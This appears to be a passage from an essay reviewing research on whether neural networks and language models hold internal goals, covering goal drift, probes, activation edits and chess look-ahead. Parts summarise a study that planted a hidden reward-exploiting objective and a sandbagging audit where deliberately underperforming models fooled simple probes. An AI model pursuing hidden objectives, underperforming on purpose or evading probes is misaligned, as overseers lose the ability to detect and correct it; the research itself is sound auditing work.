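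The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and the order mostly held in a separate test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. So the score seems to measure something fairly stable about a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

A model driven only by the objective of building the tallest tower should keep measuring as long as this helps. The results count against that being the model's only objective, but they fit both a model with the rule "measure once, then build" and a model with a second objective, such as finishing quickly. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained models to keep their outputs short. A high score wouldn't show that a model is driven by the objective either, since good heuristics can also make full use of its abilities.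 Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measuring ability separately could help with cases like the stone that can't reach the cheese, but someone must still decide which goal to test.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports mixed results from a model that had to navigate a grid. The model did equally well after changes to the grid that left the task just as hard, which suggests that it hadn't merely learned particular layouts. But irrelevant objects that resembled goals affected its behaviour, much as pictures of keys had affected the game-playing agent. The model would be distracted in this way if it followed heuristics that respond to appearances, but also if it had a real objective and was poor at recognising what satisfied it.

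### Holding on to a written goal

A model may also start with the right goal and gradually abandon it. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put models in charge of an imaginary firm's investments. The instructions gave each model a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News reports and emails then pushed it towards a different goal, such as profit, without directly telling it to switch. If a model put 80 percent of its budget into stocks that suited its assigned goal without this pressure, but only 60 percent with it, its drift score was 0.2. Arike and colleagues explicitly adopt Dennett's intentional stance and make no claims about the models' internal states.

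When the instructions told the models to maximise profit, all four drifted, with scores from 0.51 to 0.93. Adding that this was their "one and only goal" reduced the drift considerably. Models had more difficulty when they had to pursue profit temporarily as a means of reducing emissions later, and then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of profit-seeking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases in 240 runs. Models were more likely to keep unsuitable stocks than to buy them.

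Longer periods of profit-seeking led to more drift, just as longer training leads to habits in rats. The models' weights didn't change, though, so any habit had to come from the record of earlier actions in their input. When Arike and colleagues replaced that record with a single word-fragment repeated to the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced the models' past replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of strings. This suggests the models were copying patterns in their input, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

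Newer models resist this pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model tested except GPT-4o mini. The researchers then had each newer model continue a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash inherited the drift and usually drifted further. Models that reason before answering were more resistant, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a harder version, where GPT-4o mini had also spent 32 steps on a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps.

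The takeover separates two hypotheses about a written goal. If a model chooses each trade according to what would serve the goal in its instructions, it shouldn't matter much who made the earlier trades, as long as the model sells the unsuitable stocks. If it tends to continue whatever pattern is in its input, the earlier trades should matter a lot. GPT-5.1 behaved more like the first kind of model and Qwen3-235B more like the second. Several models were in between. They bought the right stocks with new money but failed to sell the wrong ones, even though they could identify the correct goal.

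Some of this behaviour may come from misunderstanding the instructions. GPT-5-mini pursued the goal imperfectly until Menon and colleagues stated more clearly that it had to use the entire budget, including the money in stocks it already held. A sensible human manager might also take her predecessor's trades as a clue to what the firm wanted. As with the robot that carries out every request, even perfect adherence to the goal wouldn't show whether the model also has a lasting aim of its own.

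Menon and colleagues also ran a test that resembles outcome devaluation. After a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, they edited its original instructions to make low emissions the goal, so profit was now worthless under those instructions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Sonnet and the GPT and Gemini models usually switched. Continuing to pursue profit looks like a habit, but the models may not have registered the edit. A rat's continued pressing is easier to interpret, because its refusal to eat the pellets shows that it has registered that they are bad.

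### Do consistent choices reveal an inner utility?

The tests so far mostly concern goals that someone assigned. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for preferences that nobody had assigned. They described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and had 23 language models choose between two at a time, answering only "A" or "B".

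Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a utility to each outcome. Because models don't always answer the same way, each utility is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The predicted probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. For example, if the two means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model should choose *x* about 76 percent of the time.

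These utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 percent. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

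An inner utility function would produce consistent choices, but so would many heuristics. A model that always preferred the outcome that helped more people, or even the one with the more cheerful description, would never prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and the results are good evidence that the models don't have an unrelated rule for each pair. But the results don't show whether the models use a stored utility or a few general rules of thumb.

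One objection is that the preferences are unstable and would change with the wording or format of the question. Mazeika and colleagues ask each question in both orders and combine the answers. This is a sensible way to remove a bias towards the first option, but it also hides some instability, because a model that always chooses "A" looks indifferent rather than inconsistent. The models also had no option to rate two outcomes as equally good or to decline to choose.

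Their most striking example has the same problem. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, yet Mazeika and colleagues say the model may deny having such preferences when asked directly. They take the choices to reveal values that the model denies having. A critic could equally say that the model has no settled view and that the two questions trigger different responses. It would help to know whether the same ranking guides the model in a task such as allocating medical supplies, and not only when it picks between lettered options. The ranking should carry over if it comes from an inner utility that drives behaviour in general, but it need not if it only reflects how the model answers survey questions.

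### Systematic and scattered failures

If a network reliably pursues the wrong goal, its mistakes should tend in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure whether they do. They run a model many times on the same task and divide its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and close to 1 if its answers are scattered around the right one.

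They found that the longer models reasoned or acted, the more their errors came from variance. This held for science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, and for models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. Harder questions take more reasoning, but difficulty didn't fully explain the result, because longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, they were equally or more incoherent, though that trend was noisy.

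Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are likely to fail in inconsistent ways that don't reflect any stable goal. But their measure can count an occasional wrong goal as incoherence. We can see this by using squared error, one of the versions they tried, on a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is A:

| The model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
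| Always C | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A 80% of the time, C 20% | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| A 80% of the time, otherwise B, C or D equally often | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.87 |

When the second model errs, it always makes the same mistake, but its score is close to that of the third, whose mistakes are scattered. So a system that pursued a harmful goal in one run out of five could look almost as incoherent as one that made random mistakes. Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks with clear right answers, because bias is undefined without a right answer, and they left the search for hidden goals to other work.

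They also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Among all possible dynamical systems (systems whose state changes over time by some rule), only a vanishingly small fraction optimise a fixed objective. Like other counting arguments, this one has the weakness that training doesn't pick systems at random. They acknowledge that considerable effort could produce an optimiser.

Whether a network's errors are systematic or scattered doesn't settle whether it has an inner objective. The CoinRun agent failed very consistently, but it may have had only a habit of going right. Hägele and colleagues found scattered errors in networks they had trained to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which means they came closer to aiming at the right point on average, but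 small errors still accumulated over many steps and left them scattered around it.

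## Looking for goals in a network's activations

The CoinRun agent kept running to the right after its coin had moved, and its behaviour didn't show whether it had an internal objective or only a habit. *High level interpretability*, an essay on detecting an AI's objectives, proposes looking inside the network for the criterion it uses to select actions. An agent that reliably brings about some outcome must select actions that lead there, whether by search or by heuristics, and it must have some criterion for selecting them. The essay defines this criterion as the agent's internal objective. In a chess engine, it is the function that scores positions, and in a thermostat, it is the stored target temperature.

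Unlike Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-objective, this one doesn't require search. It also leads to predictions. A network that can walk straight to the cheese in an unfamiliar maze must use information about where the cheese is, so that information should be in the activations wherever the network chooses its moves. The location of an object that doesn't affect its choices need not be there.

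### How a probe works

To look for such information, researchers usually use a *probe*, a small model trained to read a given piece of information from a network's activations or weights. A researcher who wanted to know whether one layer of a maze network carries the cheese's location would:

1. run the network on, say, 1,500 mazes and record that layer's activations each time;
2. label each record with the true location of the cheese;
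3. train the probe on most of the records to predict the label from the activations;
4. test the probe on the remaining records.

If the probe does much better than guessing on the test records, the location is decodable from that layer. The simplest probes are linear. To determine whether the cheese is in the left half, for example, a linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. A nonlinear probe is itself a small neural network, so it can do more of the computation needed to find the location.

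The essay reports a trial of this method on three maze networks with the same design. One had learned to go to the cheese, one to the top right corner, and one was untrained, with random weights. In the middle and later layers, probes located the cheese best in the cheese-seeking network. When the mazes also contained a red gem, probes on that network could locate the cheese and the mouse, but they located the gem only about as well as probes on the untrained network did. Both results fit the predictions.

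However, the probes also located the cheese better than chance in the untrained network, which presumably has no goals at all. Its layers transform the picture of the maze without destroying it, and shortcut connections carry earlier information straight to later layers. The essay had treated a probe's score as a stand-in for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A reader pointed out that this can't be right, and the essay now says so. If *X* is the location of the cheese, then

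*I*(*X* ; activations) ≤ *I*(*X* ; input),

because the network computes its activations from the input. By this measure, no layer could ever be a better place to look for the cheese than the original picture. A probe's score also depends on how easily a probe of that kind can extract the information.

So a successful probe shows that the probe can extract the information, but not that the rest of the network uses it. The simplest example is the corridor program with a line, "exit: 5", that it never uses. A probe may also succeed by reading something other than its intended target. If cheese usually lies in dead ends, for example, a probe for the cheese's location could rely on a representation of dead ends. A powerful probe might also compute the answer itself. Given a complete picture of a maze, it could find the shortest route even if the network never did.

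The essay mentions two other limits. The probes can't distinguish "go to the cheese" from "stay away from it", because a network that avoids cheese also has to represent where the cheese is. They also failed to pick out the goal "go to the top right corner", because they could find that corner in every network. This second failure matters more for goals acquired in training, which are usually the same for every input. A probe learns from differences between inputs, so it can learn to find cheese that moves around, but not to detect that the network always heads for cheese.

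### A language model's map of a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Raghu Arghal and colleagues apply probes to OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B. They take up Chalmers's proposal to look for a network's attitudes as well as its concepts. The model receives a square grid, 7 to 15 cells wide, as text, with symbols for walls, open cells, its own position and the goal. It reasons in writing, names one move, and then receives the updated grid.

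Arghal and colleagues recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model started reasoning, and again just before it answered. They trained a probe to predict what was in a cell from these activations and the cell's coordinates. By applying the probe to every cell, they could draw what they call the model's cognitive map.

Before reasoning, a nonlinear probe labelled 69 to 75 percent of cells correctly, depending on the size of the grid. A linear probe managed only 20 to 39 percent, according to the study's conference poster. Arghal and colleagues take the gap to suggest that the model encodes the map nonlinearly. But a linear probe of this design couldn't draw most mazes however the model encoded them. It gives each kind of cell a score of the form

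score = (weighted sum of activations) + *px* + *qy*,

where *x* and *y* are the cell's coordinates and *p* and *q* are fixed numbers for that kind of cell. It then picks the kind with the highest score. A change in the activations raises or lowers a score by the same amount everywhere in the grid. As a result, all the cells that the probe labels "wall" must form a single block with straight edges, whereas real mazes have walls scattered among open cells.

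A separate linear probe for each cell would be a fairer test. There is a precedent in work on a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Li and colleagues (2023) recovered the state of the board with nonlinear probes, and Nanda and colleagues (2023) then did so with linear ones.

The overall accuracy may also overstate how well the nonlinear probe performs. In the prompt's examples, the grid's outer cells are all walls. If that is true of every grid, 24 of the 49 cells in a 7-by-7 grid are always walls, and a probe can classify them correctly from their coordinates and the grid's size alone.

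The probe labelled the goal's cell correctly in 83 to 99 percent of cases, but it also labelled nearby cells as goals. In the largest grids, only 7 percent of the cells it labelled "goal" were the goal, which implies that it labelled about a dozen cells per grid this way. When Arghal and colleagues took only the cell the probe rated most likely, it was on average less than two steps from the goal. So the activations contain the goal's rough location, but the map as a whole is imprecise. The map's accuracy drops from 75 to 60 percent after the model has reasoned.

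### Do the model's mistakes fit its map?

A move can be a mistake in the real grid but sensible given what the model believes about the grid. Arghal and colleagues therefore worked out the best moves on both the real grid and the decoded map. Averaged over the five grid sizes, 57.9 percent of the model's mistakes in the real grid were best moves on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many of the model's failures come from inaccurate beliefs, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

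The opposite case was also common. In an appendix, they report that most moves that were mistakes on the map were correct in the real grid. Combining their percentages gives roughly the following picture for every 1,000 moves:

| | 7-by-7 grids | 15-by-15 grids |
|---|---|---|
| Best move in the real grid and on the map | 887 | 656 |
| Best move in the real grid only | 86 | 131 |
| Best move on the map only | 13 | 128 |
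| Mistake in both | 14 | 85 |

In the small grids, the map accounts for 13 of the model's 27 mistakes, but it also makes 86 good moves look like mistakes. In the large grids, it accounts for nearly as many mistakes as it adds. At every grid size, the moves fit the map slightly worse than they fit the real grid, though they should fit it better if the map accurately captured the model's beliefs.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that this is because they reduced a blurred location to a single cell. When they allowed several candidate cells for the model's position and for the goal, the moves fit the maps better than they fit the real grid. But each extra candidate makes more moves count as correct, so some improvement was inevitable.

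Some evidence still suggests that the map and the model's moves share a cause. In the largest grids, 60 percent of the model's mistakes were the best moves according to the map, while only about one in six of its correct moves were mistakes according to the map. The probe and the model may both just do badly in the same difficult grids, but that alone wouldn't obviously lead them to choose the same wrong direction.

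### Plans, and a test of whether the model uses them

Arghal and colleagues also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from one set of activations. It predicted all ten at once, so it couldn't use one prediction to help with the next. It got the first move right 66.5 percent of the time from activations recorded after reasoning and 41.5 percent from those recorded before, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. It got all of the first five moves right 7.3 percent of the time from activations recorded before reasoning, compared with 0.1 percent for random guessing.

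Random guessing is an easy standard to beat because routes through a grid often continue in a straight line. A decoder that had only the first move could beat it by repeating that move. Arghal and colleagues did check whether the decoder was solving the mazes itself. If it was, larger decoders should have done consistently better, but they didn't.

The 66.5 percent figure also shows why a failed probe proves little. By the end of the model's reasoning, its choice of move is nearly certain, yet the decoder gets that move wrong about a third of the time. The decoder uses only the activations at the last few positions in the text, while the model can draw on all the reasoning it has written.

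Arghal and colleagues used *activation patching* to test whether the model uses the information. They ran the model on a second grid, where its position or the goal had moved so that the best move was different, and copied activations from that run into the original one. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer at once, either at the grid's symbols or just before the answer, did change it. But copying every layer at the grid's symbols is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, so it doesn't show where in the network the goal's location has its effect.

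Arghal and colleagues infer that the relevant information is spread across layers. Alternatively, the model may make little use of the summary at the end of the prompt, where the probes found the map, because it can read the grid directly while it reasons. Either way, the study shows that the goal's location is decodable, but it doesn't identify a representation of the goal that the model uses.

The prompt also gave the model its goal, which was to travel from A to G. The study therefore concerns the model's beliefs, the location of an assigned goal and some upcoming moves, rather than an objective acquired in training.

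The model sometimes pursued irrelevant objects that look like goals, which hints at a tendency it had before the experiment. In a maze with a key but no door to open, it picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wasted moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. The probes had no label for keys, so they could not show whether the model represented the key as a kind of goal.

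### Progress without a destination

Arghal and colleagues could also decode how many steps remained to the goal, with an average error of about three steps. Neuroscientists have found a related signal in mice. El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, trained 13 mice to collect water from four places in a small maze in a repeating order. Each new task used different places but kept the same four-part loop. On their first attempt at a new task, experienced mice often went directly from the fourth place back to the first, before they had made that trip.

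In recordings from the medial frontal cortex of seven mice, 74 percent of neurons responded to what fraction of the route to the next reward the mouse had completed. One neuron might fire just before every reward, wherever the reward was and however long the route. The mouse's speed, the time elapsed and the distance travelled didn't explain these responses.

Rajcic and Søgaard cite this finding to argue that an animal can reach a goal without explicitly representing it, by representing its progress instead. These neurons are a bit like a progress bar, which reads 80 percent whichever file you are downloading. A researcher looking only for neurons that represent places would miss them, and even after finding them couldn't tell from them where the mouse was going.

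But the experiment doesn't show that mice lack information about the destination. El-Gaby and colleagues report that some of the same neurons also fire at a fixed point in the task after a particular step, and that together these neurons encode the whole sequence of upcoming steps. Even the general progress signal depends on the destination, because firing halfway along both a short route and a long one requires some information about the route's length. So the mice seem to combine a general progress signal with details of the current task. We can't determine from recordings alone whether any of this is a goal in Fodor's sense, because that depends on how the rest of the brain uses it.

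### Looking in the weights

An objective acquired in training has to persist from one input to the next, so the weights are a natural place to look for it. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained probes to identify a network's task from its raw weights. Both linear and nonlinear probes did no better than chance. They argue that goals are not directly encoded in the weights, because many different sets of weights can achieve the same goal. They acknowledge that the probes might have been inadequate.

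These networks may not have had goals to find. Each task was to sort points into two clusters. A network that has learned to do this gives one answer per point and doesn't steer anything towards an outcome, so its "goal" is just the function it computes.

The weights also contain more information about the task than the probes could extract. Running a network on points from both tasks and checking which points it sorts correctly would identify its task, unless the same dividing line happened to work for both, in which case there might be no difference to find. A network's answers depend only on its weights and the points, so the information that identifies the task must be in the weights.

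This is difficult for a probe because equivalent networks can have very different weights. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the order of the weights but not the network's outputs. Ten hidden units have 3,628,800 possible orders, so a training set of 1,000 such networks probably wouldn't contain the same order twice. Researchers could remove this obstacle by multiplying the layers together, because the networks were linear and the product doesn't depend on the order of the units.

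Program A from the corridor could be copied 1,000 times, with half the copies storing a 5 and half a 2. Each copy would keep that number on a different line, among many unrelated numbers. A probe that read all the numbers in order would struggle to tell the two groups apart, even though every copy explicitly stores its destination. The experiment is therefore a good reason not to expect one probe to find goals across many separately trained networks, but it is not evidence that the individual networks don't represent their goals.

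### Detecting how someone trained a network

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera instead try to distinguish policies that are good at pursuing some goal from policies that aren't, without looking for any particular goal.

They compare two ways of producing a policy π. One is to pick it at random from all possible policies. The other is to pick a reward function at random and then find a policy that does nearly as well as possible by that reward. A policy's goal-directedness is the ratio

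*G*(π) = *P*(π | random reward) / *P*(π | random policy).

This is hard to calculate directly, so Xu and Rivera generate equal numbers of policies by each method and train a classifier to predict which method produced a given policy. If the classifier assigns a policy a probability *p* of having come from a random reward, *G* is *p*/(1 − *p*). A probability of 0.8, for example, gives a score of 4. To set aside contrived rewards, they also consider *sparse* ones, which are close to zero in most situations. A policy that suits a sparse reward has a simpler goal and often has to plan further ahead.

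To approximate sparse feedback in language models, Xu and Rivera trained copies of Llama-2-7B further on maths problems. Some copies received feedback on every word-fragment of each solution, and others, the sparse case, on only one chosen at random. A classifier learned to use the copies' activations to distinguish the two groups. It also worked on models trained on a different set of maths problems, and it placed models that had received feedback on ten fragments between the other two groups.

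This classifier seems to detect an effect of training, which need not be a goal. Both kinds of copy learned to predict solutions to the same problems, but one kind got less feedback on each, so the classifier could be responding to how much the extra training changed the model. Xu and Rivera caution that it may have picked up quirks of their training process, and that they haven't shown it works on other types of model.

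In one of their simpler experiments, Xu and Rivera trained policies to drive a taxi in a small game, then altered 70 to 80 of each policy's moves so that the taxi got stuck in loops. A goal-directedness classifier rated the damaged policies about as highly as the originals. Further tests suggested that the classifier was mostly responding to how often a policy stayed where it was. Xu and Rivera count this as evidence against their method.

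### Objectives that researchers planted

These methods are hard to check without knowing what goal a network really has. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, therefore trained an objective into a language model themselves. They first taught the model about supposed errors in reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. One error was a preference for recipes that include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors, and it went on to exploit others as well, although training had never rewarded it for doing so.

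Four teams who didn't know about this training then investigated the model, and three discovered its objective. Some used *sparse autoencoders*, which break a network's activations down into many features, with only a few active at once. Researchers can work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it. These teams found signs that the model encoded information about the errors in reward models. Teams also searched the training data and tried to trick the model into revealing what it was doing. The team that failed could only talk to the model and had no access to its weights or training data.

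The sparse autoencoders mainly revealed what the model knew. A model that knew what reward models prefer but had no tendency to please them could have many of the same features. The teams could identify an objective because they combined this evidence with the model's odd behaviour. Finding that a feature for errors in reward models is active while the model adds chocolate to a curry is better evidence than finding the feature alone, but it's still only a correlation.

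The model's behaviour with unrewarded errors suggests that it had learned more than a list of separate habits. An objective like "do whatever reward models rate highly" predicts this behaviour better than a habit of adding chocolate does. But the model had learned about all the errors beforehand, and it may have picked up a general tendency to act on what it had learned, so that a request for a recipe triggers one error and a request for a poem triggers another. In that case, it would have many similar contextual heuristics and no single stored objective. If it does store a single objective, changing that one representation should stop all the biases at once.

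Later audits suggest that probes can be unreliable when someone is trying to fool them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025), one team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests, and a second team couldn't reliably identify which ones. Probes on the models' activations were more promising than methods that relied only on answers, but behaviours that the first team had trained into the models could fool simple probes. Even a reliable probe of this kind would detect only that a model was holding back on a test, and models with quite different objectives could have reasons to do that.

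## Changing a network's goal by editing its internals

The teams that audited Marks and colleagues' model found signs of its planted objective, but they couldn't tell whether one stored objective caused all its odd behaviours. To find out, someone would have to change the suspected objective inside the model and see whether those behaviours changed too. Researchers call such a deliberate change an *intervention*. It is the test closest to what Fodor demands, because he says that a goal is an inner state that causes behaviour, and intervening is the usual way to show that one thing causes another.

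Fodor also says that a state's effects depend on its content, so editing a network's goal should make the network pursue the new goal, in many situations and with its old skill. A change in behaviour alone isn't enough. Removing a spark plug changes where a car goes, but the spark plug doesn't represent a destination. Changing the address in the car's navigation device, by contrast, gives the driver equally good directions to somewhere else.

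### Just retarget the search

Wentworth turned this idea into a proposal called "Just Retarget the Search" in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). He assumes that advanced AIs will contain a general search process that accepts a target, and that they will have concepts close to the ones people care about. Engineers would then:

1. find the AI's internal concept of what it ought to pursue, such as what its user intends;
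2. find the search process;
3. set the search process's target to that concept.

The engineers would then set the mesa-objective themselves, so it could no longer differ from what they chose. They would still have to choose a good target, and Wentworth doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

*The pointer resolution problem* objects that an AI's concepts could be very fuzzy, even if something in the AI corresponds to what we care about. In the comments below Wentworth's essay, another critic doubts that the search would still work well after its goal was changed. For example, the chess program Stockfish combines search with shortcuts that are useful only for winning. If someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible, its estimates of who is winning and its tables of solved endgames would no longer help.

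Wentworth replies that a system can generate shortcuts for new goals by simplifying the problem. In a maze, for example, it can ignore the walls and use straight-line distance as a rough guide to any destination. He also says engineers should change only the outermost search and let it keep setting its own subgoals. This partly answers the worry that a goal slot might hold only temporary subgoals, like "Sacramento" on the way to Seattle. But if habits choose each subgoal, there is no outermost search to change.

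### The cheese and the corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues edited one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. With 3.5 million weights, it is tiny by current standards. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right 5-by-5 corner of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

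Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some point. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. A simple statistical model that used three distances predicted its choice correctly 82.4 percent of the time, so the choice depended partly on the layout of the maze. One of these was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which still helped predict the choice after the researchers controlled for walking distance. Only walking distance should affect a planner that bases its choice on the length of the trip, but this network was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even if it was behind a wall.

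About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations laid over the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at pictures of these channels and found 11 that were active where the cheese was. They then replaced the activations in those 11 channels with activations from a different maze. This changed the network's preferred move at the fork in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, but in only 11 percent when it was in the same place. So the channels affect the network mainly through information about where the cheese is, though they also carry other information that has a small effect.

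Probes had not shown whether such a network seeks the cheese or avoids it. Moving the signal draws this network to the new place, which shows that it seeks the cheese.

In the best-known experiment, the researchers set one of the 32,768 activations in that layer to a large positive value. The network often moved to the matching part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. It was harder to redirect to places far from its usual path to the top right.

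To measure this, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and calculated how likely the network was to take each step on the direct path to a chosen square. The typical probability per step, averaged over the squares of 13-by-13 mazes, was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At those rates, the network would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 1 percent and 3 percent of the time, respectively, although it could still reach the square after a detour. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than any of the edits, which suggests that the network has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

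They also subtracted the network's activations in a maze without cheese from its activations in the same maze with cheese. Subtracting the resulting "cheese vector" from the activations in that layer made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner drew the network towards that corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the network away.

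### What each side can claim

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network's goals are "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". People who expect networks to represent their goals can cite the fact that one small edit sent the network somewhere new, and that it still found its way around walls. The two competing aims, the effect of nearby cheese and the places where edits failed can be cited as evidence for contextual heuristics. The two sides disagree less about this network than it may seem, because a network can represent a goal that is active only in some situations.

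The edits may not have changed a goal at all. They may have changed only the network's representation of where the cheese was. Similarly, someone who is told that the bakery has moved to Station Road will walk there instead, but still want bread. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese.

A realist could reply that the signal functions as a destination, like the 5 in program A, and that a desire is whatever plays that role. But with only one object in the maze, a desire to go to a place and a belief that the cheese is there lead to the same moves. We could test which one the signal is by trying to make the network pursue another object, or avoid the cheese, without changing its information about where the cheese is.

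Alignment researchers worry about the other aim, reaching the corner, because nobody intended it. Mini and colleagues identified circuits only for the cheese. The corner is in the same direction in every maze, so a network could head for it with a general tendency to go up and right. Dennett says this kind of aim need not be stored anywhere.

### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays the game well, although its designers gave it no model of the game to plan with.

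Researchers trained probes on the network's activations to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions form a plan. The plan usually got better if the network had extra time before its first move.

To test whether the network uses the plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally takes the short route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction to a square at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar size.

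| Layer edited | Player takes the long route | Same, with random patterns | Box takes the long route | Same, with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns did surprisingly well in some cases, perhaps because anything that disturbs the short route can send the network the other way. But the probe's patterns did much better, so the network's behaviour depends on the plan roughly as we would expect from the plan's content.

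These edits changed how the network pursued its goal without changing the goal itself. The network still put every box on a target, and it had to work out most of the long route itself. We would expect this flexibility from a system with a stable goal, but the experiment doesn't show where the goal is.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at a network of the same type and found that they could read the plan from individual channels, without a probe. For example, one channel is active on the squares from which a box will move right. When they erased the information that 59 such channels carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent.

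They also worked out much of how the network makes its plan. Its weights start paths at the boxes and the targets, then extend them a few squares at a time until they meet. An obstacle produces negative activation, which spreads back along the path and erases it. If two paths compete, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that this network is a mesa-optimizer and identify the activations in its path channels as its learned value function. Positive activation spreads from targets and negative activation from obstacles, and the network uses the result to choose between paths. This is a reasonable case for calling the process a search. But the same activations serve as both the plan and its evaluation, so the network has no separate objective that an engineer could replace.

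Its preference for short routes is even less like a stored goal. The training reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, but the path channels don't represent a path's length. The network usually chooses a shorter path because the path's two ends meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network choose the longer of two routes. The network tries to save steps because of how its parts work together, just as Dennett's chess program tries to get its queen out early because of how its own parts do.

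The network's main aim is only partly represented in its channels. Some channels represent where the targets are, but the tendency to push boxes towards them comes from the weights that start paths at the targets. Changing the target channels would be like moving the targets on the screen. To make the network push boxes somewhere other than the targets, an engineer would probably have to change the weights, and none of these edits did that. For another purpose, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, and a network trained on 10-by-10 boards then solved a 40-by-40 level. This improved the network's skill without changing its aim, which is the reverse of retargeting.

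### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that combines a neural network with a hand-coded search procedure. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, removed the search and asked whether the network alone considers future moves. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version didn't.

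The network keeps separate activations for each square of the board. In each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues took the square where the player's second move should land and replaced its activations with those from a slightly altered position. In one of the later layers, this reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a move's probability from 50 percent to 13 percent. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55. A probe on the network also predicted the player's second move 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for a probe on a network with random weights.

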